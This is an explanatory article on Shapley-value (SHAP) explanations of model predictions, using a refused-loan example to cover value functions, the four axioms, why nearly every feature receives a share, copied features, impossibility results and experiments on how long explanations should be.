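# Why Shapley explanations give every feature a value, and how to explain a prediction with only a few

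## How a Shapley explanation divides a prediction

A Shapley explanation accounts for one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The model takes inputs, or *features*, and returns a number. A lender's model, for example, might use income and the number of missed payments to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. The explanation gives every feature a positive or negative amount, and the amounts add up to the difference between this prediction and some standard of comparison. These amounts apply only to this prediction, and a feature that raises one applicant's estimated risk may lower another's.

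The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together and how they might share it. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the Shapley value to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral dissertation and treats it as a normative proposal that players who contribute more to the groups they belong to should receive more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the features of a single case as the players and the model's prediction as the winnings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their method to cover several rival techniques. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then developed this into SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", the name most practitioners now use.

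### The prediction gap

Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score from eight features, and the lender refuses every application that scores above 0.515. One applicant scores 0.72 and is refused. Explaining this score requires a comparison, so each feature has a *reference value*, a value (or a distribution of values) that replaces the feature's actual value when the feature is treated as absent. An applicant with the reference value on all eight features would score 0.30. The difference, 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42, is the *prediction gap*. A Shapley explanation divides this gap among the features but does not explain the 0.30.

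A feature's Shapley value can depend a good deal on the choice of reference. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, and examined a high-income borrower whom the model would reject with a score of 0.28. When the reference was all applications, with an average score of 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00 to two decimals, and the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10. When the reference was accepted applications only, with an average of 0.05, the same model and borrower gave values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for the first three features and 0.11 for recently opened accounts. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever asks for the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, because explaining a score always means explaining why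 it differs from another score.

### Coalitions and the value function

Dividing the gap requires more than the two end points. One also has to know what the model would predict if it had only some of the applicant's features to go on. A *coalition* is a subset of features that count as present while the rest count as absent, and the *value function* $v$ gives each coalition $S$ a number, usually the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With nothing known, the loan model's value is 0.30; with all eight features known, it is 0.72. Eight features form 2⁸ = 256 coalitions, so there are 254 other values to fill in. (Game theorists usually subtract the value of the empty coalition throughout, so that it counts as zero. This changes none of the differences below.)

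Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so we have to choose how to fill in the absent features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews 26 explanation methods that all work by simulating the absence of features. They do this in many ways, such as setting the absent features to zero or training a separate model for each subset of features. Two ways matter most for Shapley explanations. In describing them, $x$ is the case to explain, $X$ is a random case from the data, $f$ is the model and $\bar{S}$ is the set of features outside $S$.

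*Interventional removal* replaces the absent features with reference values regardless of which features are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

If the reference is a single applicant $r$ rather than a whole population, this reduces to $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$. The model runs once, taking the values for the features in $S$ from the applicant whose prediction we are explaining and the rest from $r$.

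*Conditional removal* averages over the values that the absent features are likely to take, given the features that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose only the applicant's long employment is present. Interventional removal still sets the length of the credit history to its reference value. Conditional removal averages the model's output over people with equally long employment, who are probably older and have longer credit histories. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, but to approximate it they assume that features are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. According to Covert and colleagues, the SHAP software also uses the interventional version by default. The loan example uses interventional removal with a single reference applicant.

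### Averaging over the orders of arrival

Removing one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can fail to show which features produced it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko demonstrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If we hide the first input, the result is still certain to be 1, so the first input seems irrelevant. The same is true of the second, so this method credits neither input with the result.

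A Shapley explanation considers every coalition, or subset, of the inputs. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and both are. If both inputs are unknown and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Once either is known to be 1, the result is 1, so the first input revealed adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input receives 1/8. Together they account for the difference of 1/4 between the expected result and the prediction.

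The Shapley value is this average for any number of features. Imagine the features entering a room one at a time in random order. Each arrival changes the value of the coalition in the room by some amount, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds over all orders. For $n$ features, collected in the set $N$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

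The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The features in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ orders, and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. With eight features, there are 8! = 40,320 orders. Long employment and card balance are the only features before missed payments in 2! × 5! = 240 of them, so the weight of this coalition in the value of missed payments is 240/40,320 = 1/168.

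For a model with a hundred features, the number of coalitions has 31 digits, so exact computation is normally impractical. In the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, Christoph Molnar estimates that only an approximate solution is feasible in 99.9% of real-world problems. The usual approach is to sample random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution over them.

### Four axioms and one solution

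One could divide the prediction gap in infinitely many other ways. The case for this one rests on four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all features sum to the prediction gap.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- *Null feature*: a feature that changes the value of no coalition receives zero.
- *Linearity*: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.

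Linearity is the least intuitive of the four, and it is not obvious that an explanation should obey it, but it is useful in practice. Molnar points out that a random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so one can compute the Shapley values for each tree and average them.

Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule for dividing the gains that satisfies all four axioms. For any value function, the amount by which a coalition's value exceeds that of the empty coalition can be written in exactly one way as a sum of interaction terms, one for each group of features inside the coalition. One term is what missed payments add alone, another is what a high card balance adds alone, another is what the two add jointly beyond their separate effects, and so on up to the largest groups. Each term can be treated as a small game. Features outside the group are null and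 receive zero. Features inside the group are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total of those shares. Linearity then requires adding each feature's shares from all the terms, so only one division is possible. In the "1 OR 1" example, the terms are 1/4 for each input alone and −1/4 for the pair, so each input receives 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, as before.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. They consider every explanation that consists of a base value plus one number per feature, and they require local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (a feature already missing from the input receives zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's value must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three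 conditions. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 result by H. P. Young, who showed that a condition like consistency can replace linearity.

The axioms pick out one division for each value function, and different value functions lead to different divisions. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a toy model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. For an applicant who is both, they computed the Shapley values exactly. The feature "male" received 0.028 under conditional removal, 0.050 under interventional removal with the actual applicant pool as reference, and 0.375 when absent features took every possible value with equal probability. Each number is the unique Shapley value for its value function, but the axioms don't help decide which value function fits the question someone is asking.

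### The refused loan, feature by feature

The loan model is additive: its score is a constant plus one term for each feature, with no interactions.

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_8(x_8)$$

These are the Shapley values for the refused applicant. The last column gives the score as features are added one at a time from the top down, starting at 0.30.

| Feature | Shapley value | Score after joining |
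|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.16 | 0.46 |
| Long employment | −0.12 | 0.34 |
| Card balance near its limit | +0.10 | 0.44 |
| Short credit history | +0.08 | 0.52 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.07 | 0.59 |
| Loan amount | +0.06 | 0.65 |
| Few accounts | +0.04 | 0.69 |
| Recent change of address | +0.03 | 0.72 |

Seven features push the score up by 0.54 in total and long employment pulls it down by 0.12, which leaves the gap of 0.42.

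In an additive model, Shapley values can be computed without averaging over orders. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its own term changes from $g_i(r_i)$ to $g_i(x_i)$ and every other term stays the same. For example, missed payments move the score from 0.30 to 0.46 if they join first, from 0.28 to 0.44 if long employment and the card balance are already present, and from 0.56 to 0.72 if they join last. The step is 0.16 each time, so the average over all 40,320 orders is also 0.16. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the change in its own term, $g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$. Lundberg and Lee give the special case for linear models with independent features, where the value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$.

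Many models that lenders might use have interactions, so the order in which features arrive matters, as it did for "1 OR 1". The additive model is a simplification that lets a reader check every number by hand. It also shows that the eight entries don't come from averaging or interactions, because the model uses all eight features.

Eight entries account for the whole gap, but they are a lot for an applicant who wants to know why the lender said no. In *Shapley Values*, Molnar calls the method "the wrong explanation method if you seek sparse explanations", meaning explanations that name only a few features. He writes that Shapley explanations use all the features, while people prefer selective explanations. He thinks LIME, which fits a simple regression model around a single prediction, might be the better choice for laypeople. He adds that SHAP, although it builds on the Shapley value, can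 also provide explanations with few features.

Those two remarks are hard to reconcile. SHAP values are Shapley values by definition, and by Lundberg and Lee's own theorem, no other values have the same properties. All eight values in the loan example are nonzero, so if SHAP software returns only three features for this applicant, it has either left five out of the display or computed something other than the Shapley values of the original eight.

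## Why almost every feature receives a share

Efficiency requires only that the values add up to the whole prediction gap. A rule that gave all 0.42 of the refused applicant's gap to missed payments, and zero to the other seven features, would also be efficient. Efficiency therefore doesn't explain why almost every feature gets a share, though people often say it does.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a less arbitrary example. The model multiplies three inputs, each either 0 or 1, and all three are 1 in the case being explained. A 1 is very rare in the reference population, so the expected output stays near zero until all three inputs are set to 1. The Shapley value gives each input about 1/3. If the inputs were instead always set in the same order, and each received the change it caused in the expected output, the first two would receive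 almost nothing and the third would receive almost the entire gap between the average output and the prediction.

The fixed-order rule is also a counterexample to the theorem behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, without a separate symmetry condition. The rule satisfies all three conditions but gives different values, so the theorem needs symmetry as a fourth.

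### How averaging fills the list

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the family to which both rules belong. Each rule in the family uses some set of probabilities for the orders in which features can arrive, and gives each feature the average of what it adds under those probabilities. Every such rule is efficient, because the steps in every order start at the reference output and end at the prediction. The Shapley value is the rule that gives all orders the same probability.

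Equal probabilities give every coalition some weight in the average. With eight features, any one feature can join 128 coalitions of the others, and the smallest weight is 1/280. Suppose a feature adds 0.28 to one coalition with that weight and nothing to the other 127. Its Shapley value is 0.28/280 = 0.001, which is tiny but not zero, so the feature still appears on the list. A feature receives exactly zero only if it adds nothing to any coalition, or if its positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

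Features also receive shares through interactions, because Shapley's proof splits each interaction term equally among the features involved. A joint effect of three features normally gives all three a nonzero value. In a model with a hundred features, a joint effect of all of them can give every feature a nonzero value.

Even a redundant feature can receive a share. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example that divides the variance of an outcome across a population rather than a single prediction, but the averaging is the same. Feature A has variance 1. Feature B is A plus random noise, C is B plus more noise, and the outcome is C plus more noise. Each noise term has variance 1. Once C is known, A and B add no information about the outcome. If C is added first, it explains 3 units of variance and the others explain none, but if A is added first, it explains 1 unit. Averaged over the six orders,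 A receives 1/3, B receives 5/6 and C receives 11/6.

The explanation of the additive loan model has eight entries even without averaging or symmetry. The model is a sum of eight one-feature functions, and in each function the other seven features are null. By efficiency, each function's whole effect goes to its own feature. By linearity, adding the attributions for the eight functions gives the explanation of the full model.

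### When a feature receives zero

Null features are the exception. With interventional removal and a single reference applicant, a feature is null whenever the applicant's value equals the reference value, because swapping the two doesn't change the prediction. If the refused applicant had asked for the reference loan amount, the entry for loan amount would be zero and the gap would be 0.36.

Lundberg and Lee's missingness property assigns zero to features that are absent from the case. In a text model whose features are words, a review containing twelve different words has at most twelve non-zero Shapley values, however large the model's vocabulary. The loan applicant has data for all eight features, so missingness sets none of their Shapley values to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the property differently, assigning zero to any feature whose value equals its reference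 value. This version holds for the loan example but can fail under conditional removal, where an average income may still carry information about an applicant's other features.

Cancellation is rarer. Take two features with these coalition values:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

Feature 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 2 receives the whole gap of 1. Feature 1 changes the value of every coalition it joins, yet it gets the same Shapley value as a feature the model ignores.

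The balance has to be exact. If we raise $v(\{1\})$ to 1.01, feature 1 receives 0.005. In a model with continuous outputs, exact cancellation is a coincidence unless something in the model's structure produces it. It is more likely when a model has only a few possible outputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions, a feature relevant to the prediction receives zero while an irrelevant one receives a non-zero value. (Relevance here is a logical notion, tied to the sets of features that are enough to keep a prediction.) So a Shapley value of zero is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

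### What a shorter list gives up

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, so any rule that returns a shorter list than the Shapley rule does must break at least one of them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that dropping any one of symmetry, the null-feature axiom or linearity allows other ways of dividing the gap.

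Shortening the list breaks efficiency, because the remaining values no longer sum to the whole gap. The refused applicant's three largest values in absolute size are +0.16, −0.12 and +0.10. They sum to 0.14, which leaves out 0.28 of the 0.42 gap.

One could repair the sum by giving the whole gap to the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value, or dividing it equally if there is a tie. This rule is efficient, treats interchangeable features alike and gives null features nothing, so it must break linearity. Suppose the lender adds the outputs of two scoring models:

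| | Missed payments | Card balance | What the rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, model A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 to missed payments |
| Shapley values, model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 to card balance |
| Shapley values, A + B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 to card balance |

Linearity would require 0.16 for missed payments and 0.10 for the card balance in the combined model. The violation appears only when we compare the two models with their sum. The rule also violates consistency. If a model changes so that the card balance adds more than missed payments, the share given to missed payments can fall from the whole gap to zero, even though they add as much as before.

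*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a similar inconsistency in Saabas values, an older method for decision trees whose values also sum to the gap. In some very small trees, making the model depend more on a feature lowers that feature's Saabas value. The paper also infers that the method must be inconsistent because it doesn't average over all orders. This doesn't follow, since Sundararajan and Najmi's fixed-order method doesn't average either and is consistent, so the small trees are better evidence of the inconsistency.

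Crediting only one of two identical features breaks symmetry. In the "1 OR 1" example, each input has a Shapley value of 1/8. Giving 1/4 to one and zero to the other preserves the sum, but nothing in the model favours either input. There may be a reason outside the model to favour one. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a method that deliberately gives up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe it as averaging only over certain orders, such as those in which causes arrive before their effects. A feature that adds nothing beyond its causes then receives zero. This shortens the list, but somebody has to supply the causal knowledge, and the values depend on how much they supply.

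### Copied features

So far we have held the coalition values fixed, but the number of entries also depends on how we remove the absent features. The simplest example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) is a model that returns its first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and ignores the second. In the data, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the expected output is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2.

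Under conditional removal, if we know that $x_2$ is 1, we also know that $x_1$ is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. The feature added first gets credit for the whole increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4. Under interventional removal, setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$, so $x_2$, the copy, receives zero and $x_1$ receives 1/2.

If $m$ features are identical and the model uses only one of them, each comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so conditional removal gives each $1/m$ of the gap. With a gap of 0.5, a hundred such features would each receive 0.005, while interventional removal would give the full 0.5 to the one the model uses. Verdinelli and Wasserman (*Feature Importance*, 2023) find the same division when they measure importance across a whole population. They warn that each share approaches zero as the number of copies grows, so a user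 may conclude that an important feature is unimportant.

None of this violates the null-feature axiom, which requires a zero share only for a feature that never changes a coalition's value. Under conditional removal, adding the copy to the empty coalition changes the value, so the copy isn't null even though the model never uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional removal gave the other seven non-zero Shapley values too. Replacing absent features with values from one fixed reference case instead gave those seven a value of zero.

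Conditional removal also needs an estimate of how the features vary together, and a poor estimate can give every feature the same value. Suppose the refused applicant's record is in the training data and no other record shares any of its exact values. If we average only over exact matches, the first feature added identifies the applicant and moves the expected score from 0.30 to 0.72. Each of the eight features comes first equally often, so each receives 0.42/8 = 0.0525, including long employment, which lowers the score. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to make all ten values equal in this way. Averaging over similar records instead of identical ones helps, but then the values depend on how similar the records have to be.

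Copies can also change the values of other features. Suppose features A and B each raise the output by 0.30 alone and by 0.42 together, so each receives 0.21. If we add an exact copy of B as a third feature, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for conditional removal give 0.18 to A and 0.12 each to B and its copy. B and its copy together receive 0.24, more than the 0.21 B received before, although the copy adds no information. Merging the two into one feature would restore the original values. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree because they list different features.

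### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional removal, which the SHAP software uses as an approximation, is correct in principle and that the definition it approximates is wrong. They reason that an explanation of a model is about a computation, and the inputs cause its output. We can change the income we enter into the computer without changing the applicant's actual income or anything else about them. To measure an input's effect, we should therefore set that input and leave the others at their usual distribution. This requires no theory of what causes what in applicants' lives.

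Setting inputs separately can create cases that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which one feature is the product of two others. Interventional removal gives the model combinations in which the product is wrong, which it never learned to handle. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

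Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they ranked by interventional values. This result was almost guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model subtracts exactly its interventional value from the log odds.

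Their other test favoured conditional removal. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep only some of a group of correlated features. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to informative genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test has good reason to want these extra entries, and an auditor might too. Chen and colleagues show that conditional removal gives a share to body mass index in a mortality model even though the model doesn't use it. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that its makers left out.

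*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) takes a middle position. It guarantees a feature a value of zero if the feature affects neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data. This guarantee doesn't cover a copied feature, because a copied feature affects the density.

Chen and colleagues' case for interventional removal seems right for someone refused a loan, because the lender's model made the decision. Interventional removal also limits the list of non-zero values to features the model uses, while conditional removal could add anything else the lender has on file.

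### Whether the values should add up

If every short list has to give up some property, efficiency might be the one to keep. Il Idrissi and colleagues call it the critical property for explanation because it ties the values to the quantity under study. They argue that the other axioms only determine how we summarise the coalition values and can't correct a badly chosen value function.

Their argument supports requiring the shares to add up to the total, but it doesn't support giving almost every feature a share. They describe another rule that meets this requirement, called proportional marginal effects, which can give nothing to a feature that the Shapley value gives a share. In their example, the model adds two features, and a third feature that it doesn't use is correlated with one of them. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value gives the unused feature 16% of the output's variance.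 Proportional marginal effects gives it nothing and splits the variance equally between the other two.

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that importance should add up at all, especially when features interact. In the earlier product of three inputs, but with reference values of exactly 0, removing any one input takes the output from 1 to 0. One could reasonably say that each input accounts for a change of 1, but these changes sum to 3, so efficiency and symmetry reduce each to 1/3. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to measure how much a model's prediction error grows without a feature, which has a plain meaning even though the amounts don't sum to anything in particular. They acknowledge that this measure gives zero to both features when two are copies of each other, because the model can do without either one. Removing one input at a time had the same problem in the "1 OR 1" example.

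They study feature importance across a population, where it is unclear what total the features should share. For a single prediction, the total is clearly the prediction gap, but dividing that gap among the features might not tell people what they want to know.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that the values a method assigns to the features often don't tell a user how the model behaves near the case, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all. Its theorem covers every method that is complete (the paper's word for efficient) and linear, in the sense that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP is one such method. If a user has only these values to decide between two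 possible behaviours, the guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so no way of deciding can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the reference distribution must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave either way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary complexity meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the values do reveal how the model responds.

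Suppose we change the loan example so that the applicant made five recent credit applications, the reference applicant made none, and the Shapley value is +0.07. One possible model adds 0.014 to the score for each application. Another adds 0.10 over the first four applications and subtracts 0.03 for the fifth. Both models give +0.07 because the value depends only on the difference between the scores at zero and five applications. With one application fewer, the applicant's score would be lower in the first model and higher in the second.

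A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such models arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the values revealed the direction of a feature's local effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

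*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that a linear summary shouldn't be expected to capture a highly non-linear model. The objection has some force, but the models in the proof don't have to be very complicated, since two linear pieces are enough away from the case being explained. *Sum-of-Parts* also claims a more pessimistic result, that ordinary feature values fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

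The theorem still applies when the list is shortened, because a user who can't distinguish the two models using all the values can't do so using only the three largest. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. They estimate that, when checking whether a model responds to any of ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Answering the refused applicant's question about one fewer application takes only one additional run.

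## How short an explanation should be: experiments and law

The lender should decide how many of the eight entries to show the refused applicant based on what an applicant can use and what the law requires the lender to disclose. The axioms don't determine this number.

### Why people name one or two causes

Everyday explanations are short. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from possibly very many. In one of his examples, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seals strike us as an explanation, because oxygen is present at every launch. People want to know why something happened rather than something else, so they look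 for a difference between the two cases and leave out whatever they think the listener already knows.

A Shapley explanation does part of this selection automatically. In the loan example, any feature value the applicant shares with the reference applicant would receive zero, as oxygen would if we compared Challenger with a successful launch. The rest is harder to automate. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that explanation software often picks features by their weight or influence on the prediction, whereas people leave out causes that are irrelevant to the question in context. An applicant who already knows that missed payments count against them might learn more from the 0.07 for recent credit applications than from the 0.16 for missed payments.

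People also tend to prefer explanations that cite fewer causes. Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which Miller summarises, holds that, all else being equal, explanations are better if they are simpler or account for more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus.

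Lombrozo noted that participants may have chosen the single cause because it seemed more probable. If they assumed that all four conditions were equally common, having three at once would be far less likely than having one. In a similar experiment, she told some participants how common each disease was, using figures that made the separate causes together more likely than the single one. The preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear, and people chose the separate causes only when these were much more likely.

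This preference supports short lists less than it seems to. Cheryl's pregnancy and her three separate conditions are competing explanations, and the pregnancy explains all three symptoms, so the shorter explanation is also complete. The eight entries for the refused applicant, however, are all true of the model together, and dropping five of them leaves part of the prediction gap unexplained. The Challenger example is a better argument for a short list, because oxygen was a cause and people still leave it out.

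People sometimes prefer two causes to one. Leddo and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations of why Fred went to a restaurant. Participants rated "Fred was hungry" above "Fred had money in his pocket", and rated the two together higher still, even though two facts can't be more probable together than either is alone. For actions that failed, participants preferred one cause.

### Seven plus or minus two

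The number "seven plus or minus two", from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, often comes up in discussions of length. Miller compared two limits, both roughly seven. One was how many different tones, or other stimuli that vary along a single dimension, people can tell apart when they hear or see them one at a time. The other was how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once. Neither task involved understanding an explanation.

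The memory limit also applies to chunks, and what counts as a chunk depends on what the person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A loan officer may read "short credit history" and "few accounts" as one familiar problem, while the applicant sees two. An applicant who has the reasons in a letter can reread it, so they don't need to hold every reason in memory.

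Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in research on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. Their paper, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods for generating them. Researchers generally agree that a good counterfactual changes few features, but Keane and colleagues found that these researchers rely on intuition, sometimes with a loose appeal to the limits of working memory. Few researchers give a number, and those numbers range from one or two features to between eight and thirty.

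### Following an explanation

Covert and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. The seemingly contradictory experiments on length are easier to reconcile if we sort them by what participants had to do, because some tasks require a more complete explanation than others.

Lage and colleagues studied people who had to apply an explanation. They made up aliens whose meals or medicines depended on a set of if-then rules, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one observation would change it. The researchers recruited 150 people for each version, and 59 in the meal version and 69 in the medicine version passed the screening questions.

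Each extra line added about one second to the time participants took to answer correctly (1.01 seconds for meals and 1.17 for medicines), so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. Participants also found longer rule sets slightly harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The paper is inconsistent about which time effect is statistically significant. In the text it is the meal effect, but the p-values in the table (0.003 for meals, 0.00001 for medicines) point to the medicine effect once we correct for the number of tests.

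The kind of question mattered more than the length. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would alter the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Each new concept introduced in the rules added about six seconds. Readers were also faster when a long condition appeared in full than when it had a name defined elsewhere, so shortening a list by inventing labels for groups of features may slow readers down.

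An earlier set of experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a similar pattern. The length of an explanation clearly affected response time and satisfaction but had much weaker effects on accuracy. Later researchers sometimes cite this work as evidence that long explanations overload people, but a few extra seconds with no significant loss of accuracy is weak evidence of overload. Lage and colleagues suggest that, because they asked people to put accuracy first, any difficulty may have shown up as slower responses instead of more errors.

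Their result may not carry over to Shapley values. A reader of if-then rules can look for the one that applies and ignore the others, but every line in a list of contributions applies, so a reader who wants to reconstruct the score has to combine them all.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to that situation. The researchers asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. Some participants had a model that used two features, bathrooms and square footage, and others had one that used all eight. Half of the participants with each model could see its coefficients. That made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers built the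 two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on the ordinary apartments.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worse at this than the other groups with a model, including those who saw no coefficients. In an unplanned analysis, this group also made the largest errors when estimating the actual prices. The results held with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high.

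Being able to predict the model did not lead participants to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by adopting the model's prediction, but those who saw the simple model's coefficients followed their model no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model as a black box. In the first experiment, the group that saw the coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second.

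This experiment is the best evidence for the value of few features, but it concerns simpler models. The two-feature model used only two features, so its short explanation left nothing out. If the lender shows the refused applicant two of eight entries, the other six still affect the score, and an applicant who tries to predict the model's output from those two will sometimes be wrong. The experiment didn't test whether people do better with a shortened list than with a full one.

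### Judging a model and catching its mistakes

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. They suspected that the coefficients drew attention away from the odd combination of rooms. When they added a note pointing it out in a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared. It's not clear that fewer features would have had the same effect, since the comparison pooled the two-feature and eight-feature versions.

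Shapley values may not help people judge whether a prediction is correct, even when the list is short. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to decide whether a model with five features had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students were right 59% of the time when they saw the person's data and the model's confidence, and 61% of the time when they also saw the SHAP values. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test showed that it was smaller than five percentage points, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful. The students also reported nearly the same mental effort with and without the SHAP values. The researchers had expected SHAP to save effort mainly when a case has too many features to keep in mind, and five may be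 too few to test that.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied how many features an explanation listed. They showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, one trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data, and asked which would be more accurate on new listings. Each person saw ten pairs, with the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features listed. The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

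The paper reports results separately for "dense" and "sparse" conditions, which describe the data, not the length of the explanation. The dense data had 19 numerical features. The sparse data added eight more, six of them categories coded as columns of zeros and ones. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly 69.5% of the time with the sparse data and 52.6% with the dense data, but this difference doesn't show that sparse explanations work better.

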